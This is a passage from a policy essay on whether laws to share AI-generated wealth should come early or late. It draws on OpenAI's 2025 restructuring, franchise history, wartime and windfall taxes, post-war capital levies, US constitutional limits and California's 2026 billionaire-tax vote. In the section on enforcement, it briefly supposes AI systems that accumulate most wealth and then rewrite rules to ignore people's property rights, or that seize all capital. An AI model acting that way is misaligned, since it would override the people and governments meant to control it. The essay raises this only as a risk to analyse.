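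OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

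Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived. This is an advantage because, under the cap, the nonprofit had to wait for those resources until investors had received everything they were due.

An invented example shows what the nonprofit may have given up. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, their returns were capped at ten times that, or $100 billion, and the nonprofit received everything above the cap. The table compares the nonprofit's claim with 26 percent of the shares. It leaves out the warrant and any later share issues.

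| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,900 billion | $1,300 billion |

The nonprofit does better with the shares if returns are modest, but far better with the cap if they are enormous. If returns could only be $100 billion or $5 trillion, the nonprofit would lose money on average by exchanging the cap for shares if the chance of the larger return were above 0.7 percent. A large enough warrant could make up the difference. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the warrant's value as unspecified and notes that the nonprofit no longer receives any above-cap profits.

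State attorneys general had a say because they oversee charities. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans for more than a year before declining to object. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and that its safety committee can stop a product's release.

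The attorneys general therefore helped preserve the nonprofit's formal control but allowed the profit cap to be removed. *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, lists fair treatment of the nonprofit among the points that Jennings reviewed. Fairness was hard to judge because the value of the old claim depended on the chance of extreme profits. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's remaining control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

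The OpenAI case shows a serious risk of contingent rules. The company replaced its promise to share extreme profits before the nonprofit had collected any of them. An ownership stake could also have been renegotiated, but it would have given the nonprofit something of obvious value from the start.

It also matters who can agree to change the contract. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the for-profit company's board. A stronger contract would give the claim to an independent body whose consent the company needed for changes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the recipients of windfall money could own part of the company, have it pay their legal fees, and have access to any AI system that gave it an advantage in court.

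## Whether people keep the power to tax once their labour matters less

Keeping an early law in force until the gains arrive, or passing one afterwards, depends on how much influence the public still has once employers, armies and tax authorities no longer need most people. No country has been in that position. The closest evidence comes from periods when governments needed ordinary people unusually badly, such as the world wars, and from states that needed them less because they had oil revenue.

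### Why elites extended the vote

In the 19th century, the rich in much of Europe gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. The rich could have promised to share more of their wealth instead, but the poor had little reason to expect them to keep that promise once the threat had passed.

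In their model, a rich minority rules, and a poor majority can occasionally overthrow it, for example during a slump or after a lost war. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth. In quiet years, the rich set taxes at zero. When a revolt threatens, they can pay transfers and keep power, or they can give the poor the vote and let the majority set the tax.

Suppose 80 poor people earn $10,000 a year each and 20 rich people earn $110,000. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because above that rate owners move their production out of the taxed economy. Sharing the revenue equally raises a poor person's income to $18,000. A revolt would destroy 60 percent of the economy and leave each poor person with $15,000 a year.

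If a revolt is possible in only one year in ten, the rich will soon stop paying transfers. To someone who values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the transfers are worth about as much as a steady income of $11,500 a year. The poor would do better to revolt, so the rich have to offer them the vote, which secures $18,000 every year. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the same transfers are worth about $17,300 a year, and the rich can keep power by paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

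Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence is strongest for Britain, where riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations, such as competition between parties for new voters, but the Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election. They accept that changing values did more than fear of revolution to win British women the vote, but point out that it had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor, so it is weak evidence that the rich would share their wealth out of principle.

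If surveillance and autonomous weapons made revolt impossible, the rich in this model would never pay transfers unless the poor already had the vote. If revolt were still possible but soon would not be, the poor would have good reason to demand a lasting change at once, which is close to the argument for passing laws to share AI-generated wealth before it arrives.

However, most adults in rich countries can already vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. If so, the majority keeps setting taxes after the threat of revolt has disappeared, and laws to share the wealth can wait. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed parties, but they acknowledge that coups happen. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in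 1851. The model therefore supports waiting only if voters can keep the vote once they can no longer threaten revolt.

In the model, the rich can easily stop their payments, which also supports the earlier case for spreading ownership. South Korea redistributed half its agricultural land in 1949, when its government feared communism. The country remained relatively equal but did not become a democracy until much later, so wider ownership did not quickly bring political power.

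### When governments taxed the rich heavily

The vote does not seem to have been enough to produce high taxes on top incomes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and found no evidence that extending the vote raised them. They did find a large effect from wars in which countries mobilised mass armies. Mobilisation was associated with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate, depending on the statistical method.

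Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* reports that top income tax rates never exceeded 10 percent before 1914. During and immediately after the First World War, countries that had mobilised adopted rates above 70 percent. The table shows estimates that Scheve and Stasavage cite for total taxes in Britain as a percentage of income.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
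|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

In 1913, Britain's richest people paid only a slightly larger share of their income in tax than its poorest. By 1918 they paid about five times the share that the poorest did, and most of the increase lasted through two decades of peace. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a rise in British taxes from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927 as a result of the wider vote, but that period includes the First World War, which complicates their claim. Their case has better support in prewar changes such as free schooling in 1891 and the pensions and health insurance that Liberal governments introduced between 1906 and 1914.

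Scheve and Stasavage explain the wartime taxes by fairness, arguing that voters support heavy taxes on the rich when they think the state has favoured the rich in some other way. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. After the government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" too, and the government introduced an income tax in July.

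Another possible explanation is that ordinary people had bargaining power, because a government that needs millions of soldiers has to keep them willing to fight. If governments taxed the rich for this reason, automated armies would remove it. If they were instead responding to voters' demands for equal sacrifice, voters might make a similar demand of AI owners who had profited from public research or subsidies. Scheve and Stasavage found that speeches about compensation became more common in British tax debates during the war, which supports the fairness explanation. But they warn that these arguments "cannot be invented out of thin air", and they think mass mobilisation was already becoming rarer because precision weapons had made large armies less useful.

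Votes still mattered during the wars. In one set of estimates, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in countries without them. In another set, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. If the first estimates are right, people need both the vote and a strong grievance to win heavy taxes on the rich.

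Scheve and Stasavage found that higher top tax rates were followed by lower income inequality, but high inequality was not followed by higher top rates. The second finding is the most worrying for people who would wait until the gains are visible, because extreme AI fortunes alone might not create demand for new taxes.

Even the effect of war on progressive taxes varied. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries whose factories and other capital had suffered severe damage raised these taxes much less, because they worried about paying for reconstruction. A government that thought it was losing a race to build data centres might limit tax rises for a similar reason.

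### Whether oil weakens democracy

Oil, like AI, can give a government money without much work from its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some evidence for three explanations, all of which could also apply to AI: oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their citizens are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that help people organise.

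Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their estimates suggested a benefit to democracy.

The results differ largely because the researchers made different comparisons. Suppose a kingdom was autocratic for a century before it found oil and still is, while its neighbour has no oil and has always been a democracy. Comparing the two countries links oil with autocracy, but older differences between them may explain the link. Comparing the kingdom with its own past shows no change, which would miss real harm if the kingdom would have become a democracy without oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to deal with this problem by comparing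 oil producers with other countries in the same region.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. This suggests that oil's effect depends on who receives the money. If the same applies to AI, a tax or public stake that makes the state rich could free it from depending on its citizens, even though the law was meant to help them.

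The oil studies are weaker evidence about countries such as the United States, because they are mainly about whether autocracies become democratic. Before the new revenue arrives, an established democracy already has parties, courts and voters who expect to be heard.

### Why countries support people who do not work

Rich countries spend heavily on people with little power to strike or fight. According to the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2023*, member countries spent an average of 7.7 percent of GDP on public pensions for retired people and survivors in 2019. Italy spent about 16 percent. Support for disabled and sick people costs roughly another 2 percent of GDP on average.

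Sterri, who doubts that the public will keep its power, describes retired people as already living on a form of basic income. But most retired people have worked and paid taxes for decades, and many pension systems pay more to people with longer work records. The first workers to lose their jobs to AI could also justify an income by their past work, but their grandchildren might never have worked.

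Pensions are also popular partly because the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves and have elderly parents who would otherwise need their help. Disabled people can receive public support without a long work record, but taxpayers may see disability benefits as insurance because any worker can become disabled. The owner of an AI company is much less likely to expect to need benefits for displaced workers.

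Retired people also vote in large numbers. Displaced workers would have the same advantage, and under transformative AI they might be most of the electorate. Their votes are the best reason to expect support to continue, as long as elections still determine what governments do.

Paying everyone would also cost far more than paying only people aged 65 or older, who make up about 18 percent of the population in OECD countries. If payments were equally generous relative to average income, the cost would rise from 7.7 percent of GDP to about 43 percent.

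Trammell and Ho are right that governments can support people whose labour has little market value. But nobody has tested whether governments would do so if most people's labour had little value and most taxpayers had no prospect of ending up in the same position.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues say they think votes would count for less if human labour did. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work. AI would remove the need for human work, and they expect deliberate control to weaken as a result.

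In Kulveit and colleagues' account, as in the intelligence curse, states rely less on workers' taxes and fear revolt less. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in the UK. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. Automated forces might not refuse, and if AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might find it too complex to use or challenge.

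Unlike Drago and Laine's argument, this one implies that rulers and owners could also lose control, even if no AI system plans to seize it. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every major purchase, while its rival lets an AI system decide in seconds. If the rival earns more, the first company has to copy it or lose business. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Each decision to hand over authority can make sense for the company or government making it, even as people as a whole lose influence.

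Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone a basic income would shift the burden of serving people from the economy to the state, just when the state is losing its own reasons to serve them. They support progressive taxes on AI revenue but expect them to be mostly a stopgap, because companies will try to avoid them and countries that give up growth may fall behind those that don't.

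Owning shares might not solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that capital does not protect its owners' power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Citizens who owned AI shares might similarly receive dividends for a time while new companies or AI systems came to control more of the economy. An early public stake would have to include new companies as they appeared.

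In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that slows it, such as people organising against it. He argues that people will respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could produce strikes, new parties or restrictions on AI while workers still had bargaining power.

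Some workers have already resisted automation. Dorrell notes that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, and that US dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they wanted. But both groups won by withholding work that employers still needed. Their success shows that people may act while they have that leverage, but not that they could win similar protections after losing it.

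Jedlička's criticism is also slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But they do not show that companies would win, and tobacco companies eventually faced much stricter regulation.

Conflict might not lead to sharing, either. Jedlička expects it to make the future less predictable, with sudden changes and reversals. Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Mass unemployment can turn voters against democracy instead of making them demand better support. Even someone who thinks democracies can usually defend themselves therefore has a reason to help displaced workers before a crisis.

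### Who would enforce the law

Most arguments about sharing laws assume that a human government will still be able to enforce them. If AI systems seized all capital, a scenario that Growiec and colleagues set aside, it would not matter whether people had acquired their claims in 2027 or 2037.

People could also lose their wealth while the legal system still worked. Suppose the law allowed AI systems to own property, perhaps so that they could trade more easily. If AI systems started with 1 percent of all wealth, earned 20 percent a year on it and reinvested everything, while people earned 10 percent and spent half of that, AI systems would own more than half of all wealth after about 35 years. They might then have both the power and a reason to change the rules, keeping their own property rights and ignoring people's.

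If a small group kept control of the AI systems instead, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, as L Rudolf L fears. A sharing law would then give them no way to enforce payment. Even the off switches that Trammell and Ho imagine would protect citizens only if nobody could disable them.

This doubt reduces the value of both early and late rules, so it has a limited effect on the choice between them. In the earlier comparison, an early rule had an expected yield of $60 billion a year and did $10 billion of expected damage, which made it equal to a late rule with a 25 percent chance of passing. Suppose there is also a 40 percent chance that no human government will be able to enforce anything once the gains arrive. The early rule's expected yield falls to $36 billion and the late rule's to $30 billion. The early rule still does $10 billion of expected damage, because the damage occurs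 when the gains never come. Waiting is then slightly better, and a late rule needs only about a 22 percent chance of passing to equal the early one.

Keeping AI systems under human control and governments answerable to voters would make every sharing law more valuable. Passing such a law early is an advantage only if it helps with one of those aims, for example by giving millions of people the means to defend democratic government.

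### What to watch over the next few years

Some of this disagreement should become easier to judge as AI replaces more workers. The table lists observations that would favour each side.

| What to watch | Would favour early rules | Would favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Support for people who lose work to AI | Legislatures cut it as more people need it | Legislatures expand it, even for people with short work records |
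| Taxes on capital | Rates stay flat or fall while the labour share falls | Rates rise without a war |
| Strikes over automation | Employers use AI to keep operating and concede little | Unions still win a share of the savings |
| Elections | Governments restrict voting, or neglect displaced workers and stay in office | Voters replace governments that neglect displaced workers |
| Government revenue | Services for citizens get worse as AI taxes replace wage taxes | Services hold up or improve |

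Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring control as well as income. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how large a part they play in writing laws and running security forces. Rapid increases in these measures would give more reason to doubt that people could enforce the tax laws, even if wages and public services were still improving.

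Evidence for waiting will be less reliable than evidence for early rules. If a legislature taxes AI profits in 2028, when most voters still have jobs, that will not show it could do the same when few voters had jobs. Better evidence would come from towns or occupations where AI had already replaced most workers, particularly if those people kept winning support after losing the power to strike.

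## Whether wealth can be taxed after it has been made

A government that waits until AI fortunes exist can tax them in two ways. A capital levy takes part of the wealth owners have already built up. An excess-profits or windfall tax takes part of unusually high profits, which may still be coming in when the law passes. Several countries used both around the two world wars, and their experience is the best evidence on how much a law can collect when it is passed after the wealth has been made.

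### Why a surprise levy is hard to repeat

Suppose an investor can spend $100 million on a data centre this year that will be worth $120 million next year. She could earn 10 percent elsewhere, so she builds only if she expects to end up with at least $110 million. The government promises not to tax the data centre, and she builds it. A year later, the government breaks its promise and takes 20 percent of its value, or $24 million. The data centre has already been built and she can do nothing to change the bill, so the tax does not discourage her from investing in it.

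The next investor has seen this happen. If she expects the same levy, she expects to keep only $96 million of her $120 million, so she does not build. The government then collects nothing, and the country loses a worthwhile project. Even a 42 percent chance of the levy would deter her, because its expected cost would be slightly more than the $10 million she hoped to gain.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A government gains by breaking a promise once others have acted on it, so people stop believing the promise. A smaller tax announced in advance can raise more revenue. If the law had set the levy at 5 percent from the start, the investor would expect to keep $114 million, so she would build the data centre and pay $6 million in tax.

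Investors who expect very high profits are harder to deter. Someone who thought her $100 million would become $300 million would invest even if she were certain of a 20 percent levy. Fear of a late levy would therefore do the most damage to investments that promise little more than the normal return, and less to the companies most likely to produce enormous fortunes.

The mistrust can also spread to other taxes. Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund, asks what would stop a government that had imposed a surprise levy from suddenly refusing to let companies deduct depreciation on past investments.

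Korinek and Lockwood include a one-time tax on initial capital in their model, but they do not recommend it. Such a tax raises the problem of time inconsistency, and owners could call it expropriation. They prefer a consumption tax, which also collects from existing wealth when its owners spend it. If a government introduced a 50 percent consumption tax after the AI fortunes were made, it would cut what those fortunes could buy by a third. A 100 percent tax would cut it by half. But the government could be tempted to raise the rate again once owners had built new fortunes, so with a consumption tax it would also need to make a credible promise not to do so.

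O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, thinks economists exaggerate the credibility problem. Voters often dislike new taxes, even on the rich, which makes it harder for a government to repeat a levy. Iceland and Ireland extended temporary wealth taxes after the 2008 financial crisis, but both faced a backlash and the taxes soon expired. O'Donovan also argues that people will believe a levy is a one-off if it covers the cost of a clearly one-off event, such as a world war. They have less reason to believe it if the money pays for everyday spending.

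The arrival of transformative AI would be an exceptional event, so people might believe a government that said it would impose a levy only once to start a public investment fund. They would be less likely to believe this of a levy to replace lost wage taxes, because the government would need the same money again the following year.

### Excess-profits taxes in wartime

Taxes on unusually high profits can start late and still raise a lot if the profits continue. Britain introduced its Excess Profits Duty in 1915, about a year after the First World War began, and backdated it to the start of the war. The rate began at 50 percent and reached 80 percent in 1917. The duty supplied roughly a quarter of Britain's tax revenue during the war. The United States passed its main excess-profits tax, with rates of 20 to 60 percent, in October 1917, six months after it entered the war.

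Both countries set higher rates in the Second World War. Britain raised its rate from 60 percent in 1939 to 100 percent in 1940, and the American rate reached 95 percent by 1944. Both governments ended the taxes soon after each war.

The hard part is deciding which profits are excessive. Britain mainly compared a company's profits with its pre-war profits, though companies that had earned little before the war could use a set return on their capital instead. The American law of 1917 exempted a return of 7 to 9 percent on invested capital.

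The choice would matter a great deal for AI, because a comparison with past profits would penalize companies that had spent heavily before they earned anything. A company might invest $200 billion, break even for years and then earn $60 billion a year. If the law compares this with past profits, all $60 billion is excess, and an 80 percent tax takes $48 billion and leaves the company $12 billion, a return of 6 percent. If the law instead exempts a normal return of 8 percent, or $16 billion, only $44 billion is excess, and the tax takes $35.2 billion and leaves the company $24.8 billion, a return of 12.4 percent.

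Very high rates also encourage waste. At 80 percent, a company that spends an extra dollar on offices or advertising gives up only 20 cents of after-tax profit, and at 100 percent it gives up nothing.

### Two later windfall taxes

Britain's 1997 windfall tax applied to profits that companies had already earned. Earlier Conservative governments had sold state-owned utilities, including water, electricity and telephone companies, at prices that critics considered too low. The Labour Party promised to tax the companies and did so within months of its election in May 1997. The law valued each company at nine times its average annual profit after tax in the first four years after its sale. It then subtracted the sale price and took 23 percent of the difference:

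tax = 23% × (9 × average annual profit − sale price)

A company that the government sold for £1,000 million and that then earned an average of £200 million a year had a value of £1,800 million under this formula. Its gain was £800 million and its tax was £184 million.

The formula worked as a steep retroactive tax on profits, although it looks like a tax on an undervalued sale. The company made £800 million in profits over its first four years, and a 51.75 percent tax on the part above £444 million also comes to £184 million. The US Supreme Court relied on this equivalence in *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013) when it decided how American law should treat the British tax.

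The tax raised about £5.2 billion in two instalments. Companies could do little to avoid it, because it depended on sale prices and profits already in their accounts. However, it did not necessarily fall on the people who had made the money. An investor who bought shares cheaply in the original sale and sold them in 1995 kept her gain, while the buyer bore part of the tax.

The European Union (EU) acted faster after energy prices soared in 2022. A regulation passed that October required member countries to collect at least 33 percent of the excess profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies, or to adopt an equivalent measure. Excess profits were those in 2022, 2023 or both that were more than 20 percent above the company's average for 2018 to 2021. If a company had averaged €1 billion and earned €3 billion in 2022, the first €1.2 billion was exempt, and the company owed €594 million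 on the rest at the minimum rate. The European Commission expected the levy to raise about €25 billion.

The EU could act within months partly because the companies already reported their profits and the price rise was easy to see. AI gains might be spread across many industries, so a similar law would have to cover far more of the economy or miss much of the money.

### What the post-war capital levies raised

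Capital levies tax fortunes even when their owners never sell anything. The table shows four levies from the 1940s and 1950s, using figures from O'Donovan, Brassac (2026) in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, and a history by Japan's Ministry of Finance, *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*.

| Country | Date of valuation | Law passed | Rate | Time to pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
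| Belgium | October 1944 | October 1945 | 5% | 7 years | Raised 21% of 1945 national income |
| France | June 1945 | August 1945 | 3–20% | 4 years | Bills of 12% of 1945 national income, including a tax on wartime gains |
| Japan | March 1946 | Autumn 1946 | 25–90% | Extensions of up to 2 years | Raised over 10% of national income in the year of collection |
| West Germany | June 1948 | August 1952 | 50% | 30 years | Bills of about 60% of 1952 national income |

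Each valuation date in the table is earlier than the law. Owners who sold, hid or spent their wealth after that date still owed the tax.

Japan combined its levy with other controls. According to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*, the American-led occupation authorities ordered the government to tax wartime profits in November 1945. The levy took almost another year, but in February 1946 the government froze bank deposits and made people exchange their old banknotes, which kept much of the money from disappearing in the meantime. The tax, which even the imperial family had to pay, rose through 14 brackets from 25 percent on assets above ¥100,000 to 90 percent on assets above ¥15 million.

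Japan also discouraged false valuations by letting the government buy any asset at the value its owner had declared if it thought that value was too low. An owner who valued a ¥1 million house at ¥400,000 risked having to sell it for ¥400,000.

Japan's Ministry of Finance records only 48 cases in which the top rate applied and thinks the tax probably fell hardest on people with ¥300,000 to ¥1 million. Most people paid with assets instead of cash, and the government then sold many of those assets. A separate 100 percent tax cancelled most of the war compensation the government owed companies and individuals.

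West Germany's 50 percent rate was less drastic than it sounds because families could pay over 30 years. A family with 100,000 marks owed 50,000, or about 1,667 marks a year before interest. That was 1.7 percent of its original wealth, which many families could pay out of income. Brassac calculates that the levies raised an average of 2.2 percent of national income a year in the 1950s, 0.9 percent in the 1960s and 0.3 percent in the 1970s. The share fell because the payments stayed fixed in marks while prices rose and the economy grew.

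Inflation did much more damage in France, where prices rose by about 50 percent a year. A taxpayer who owed 100 francs paid in four yearly instalments of 25 francs, but the last payment was worth about 7 of the original francs, and all four together were worth about 60. A late levy on AI wealth could avoid this loss by raising the instalments in line with prices.

France also tried to tax wartime gains separately, at rates of up to 100 percent. Brassac finds that deductions and exemptions reduced the bills to only about 9 percent of declared gains, and that an unknown but probably large part of the gains escaped the tax entirely. To measure the gains, officials had to compare people's wealth in 1945 with their wealth in 1940. A government that wanted to tax only the wealth people had gained from AI would have to make the same kind of comparison, which would be easier with good ownership records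 from before the boom.

### Why most earlier levies failed

In an influential 1989 study, mainly of the levies that followed the First World War, the economist Barry Eichengreen argued that a democratic government has to debate a levy before passing it, so owners learn of it in time to move or hide their wealth. Germany and Austria suffered substantial capital flight. Hungary soon repealed its levy after landowners and farmers opposed it. Czechoslovakia did better because it acted quickly and controlled the movement of capital, but still raised only about half of what it had expected.

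Eichengreen considered Japan's post-war levy the clearest success, and he thought it succeeded because an occupying power imposed it. Owners had less opportunity to block or evade it. They also had less reason to blame Japan's later elected governments, so the levy did not damage trust in those governments' promises.

O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen left out the levies in Western Europe after 1945. West Germany's parliament passed the largest after years of public debate, and neither the German nor the French levy seems to have caused large-scale capital flight. Democracies can therefore impose large capital levies on wealth that already exists.

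But those governments had advantages that a government taxing AI wealth would probably lack. Currency reforms helped officials find out what people owned, and strict controls made it hard to move money abroad. Voters also had a strong reason to support a levy, because bombing had destroyed some families' property and left their neighbours' intact.

AI wealth may also be harder to value, because share prices can fall sharply after the valuation date. Suppose a founder's shares are worth $10 billion on that date and she owes half of that, $5 billion. If the shares then fall to $4 billion, she owes more than she has. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes US share valuations in August 2026 as historically high, so this is a real danger. If the founder could pay with half of her shares instead of cash, she and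 the public would each bear half of the fall. French companies paid slightly more than half of their part of the 1945 levy in shares, and Belgian companies seem to have had to pay in shares.

### What the US Constitution allows

Congress can backdate taxes, at least by a year or so. In 1986, it created a tax deduction to encourage people to sell shares to employee ownership plans. The law was so loosely worded that Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, could save the estate about $2.5 million in tax by buying shares and reselling them to such a plan. Congress closed the loophole in December 1987 and applied the change to earlier sales. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the change even though Carlton had relied on the original law. The Court required only that the change serve a legitimate purpose by rational means.

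But the Court also noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little more than a year. The ruling would probably protect a tax passed in late 2035 on AI profits from that year, but a tax passed then on profits from 2027 would be much riskier.

In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress can tax wealth or unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. The case concerned a one-time tax on profits that American-owned foreign companies had earned since 1986 but had not paid out. Charles and Kathleen Moore, who owned part of an Indian company, were billed about $15,000 and argued that they had received no income. The Court upheld the tax because the company itself had received income, which Congress could treat as belonging to its shareholders. Four of the nine justices indicated that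 the Constitution allows an income tax only on gains that someone has realised.

A federal wealth tax may also face the apportionment rule, under which each state must pay a share of any "direct" tax in proportion to its population. Two states with 10 million people each would therefore owe the same amount, say $3 billion. If one has $3 trillion of taxable wealth and the other has $100 billion, the tax rate would be 0.1 percent in the richer state and 3 percent in the poorer one. Congress would be unlikely to pass a tax with such unequal rates. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from the rule, but whether a wealth tax counts as direct is disputed. The rule does not apply to state taxes, so California could tax wealth without apportionment.

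A compulsory transfer of shares also raises a problem under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Taxes do not normally count as takings, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. Owners of an AI company could argue that their shares deserve the same protection.

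A bill in the Senate would require certain AI companies to transfer half their equity to a public fund, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the companies or their shareholders may challenge it as unconstitutional. Supporters could answer, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue, that the government may collect a tax in shares instead of cash. But if the transfer is a tax on a company's value, opponents can call it a direct tax and demand apportionment. Congress might avoid both objections by taxing the privilege of doing business as a corporation, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1911. However, no court has ruled on a tax that takes half of a company.

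If courts did require compensation, a late transfer would be no better for the public than buying the shares at a price that already included the gains. A company's early agreement to give up shares later would be much safer in court, because the company would have no taking to challenge.

### California's vote on taxing billionaires

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The measure would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on residents with more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement assets. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that it would have applied to about 250 people. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare.

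Voters also narrowly approved a rival measure, Proposition 42. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that it bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, as well as retroactive taxes. State legislators cannot override the ban, though voters could undo it in another ballot. An attempt to pass a late tax can therefore leave a government with less power to tax than before, as California has now given up the backdated valuation that the post-war levies depended on.

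Wealthy opponents had good reason to spend heavily, because the tax was supposed to collect $100 billion. Their main committee raised more than $333 million, which was about a third of one percent of that amount and about ten times what supporters raised. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave $102 million. This spending fits the fear that very wealthy people can block taxes on their fortunes.

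But money may not fully explain the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, and Newsom preferred a national one. In the same election, Californians indefinitely extended a higher income tax on people who earn more than about $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. Voters may be more willing to tax high incomes than wealth.

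The tax also had a credibility problem of the kind O'Donovan describes. Supporters expected healthcare cuts to cost California about $20 billion a year, so the $100 billion would have lasted about five years. Billionaires could reasonably expect the state to seek another tax after that. The union plans another attempt in 2028 if the legislature does not find the money.

### How many billionaires left

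The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, so they could not have avoided it by moving later. But the union had announced its plan in autumn 2025, which left a few weeks to move. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford University study of billionaires who had left, including Brin, his Google co-founder Larry Page, and the investor Peter Thiel. They took about $540 billion, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth, out of reach of the tax. The researchers concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion.

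Departures alone do not explain an estimate that low. If $540 billion was 30 percent, the total was $1.8 trillion, and a 5 percent tax would have raised $90 billion from all of it, or $63 billion without the people who left. The remaining $33 billion of the shortfall must come from something else, perhaps exempt assets or low valuations.

Some economists were less worried. Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax, and economists who favored it pointed out that venture investment in California had risen since it was proposed. Both findings could be true, because a billionaire can move to another state while her company, its employees and its investors stay. If so, departures reduce a state's revenue from wealth taxes and the billionaires' income taxes, but do less harm to its economy.

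### What a late tax can still reach

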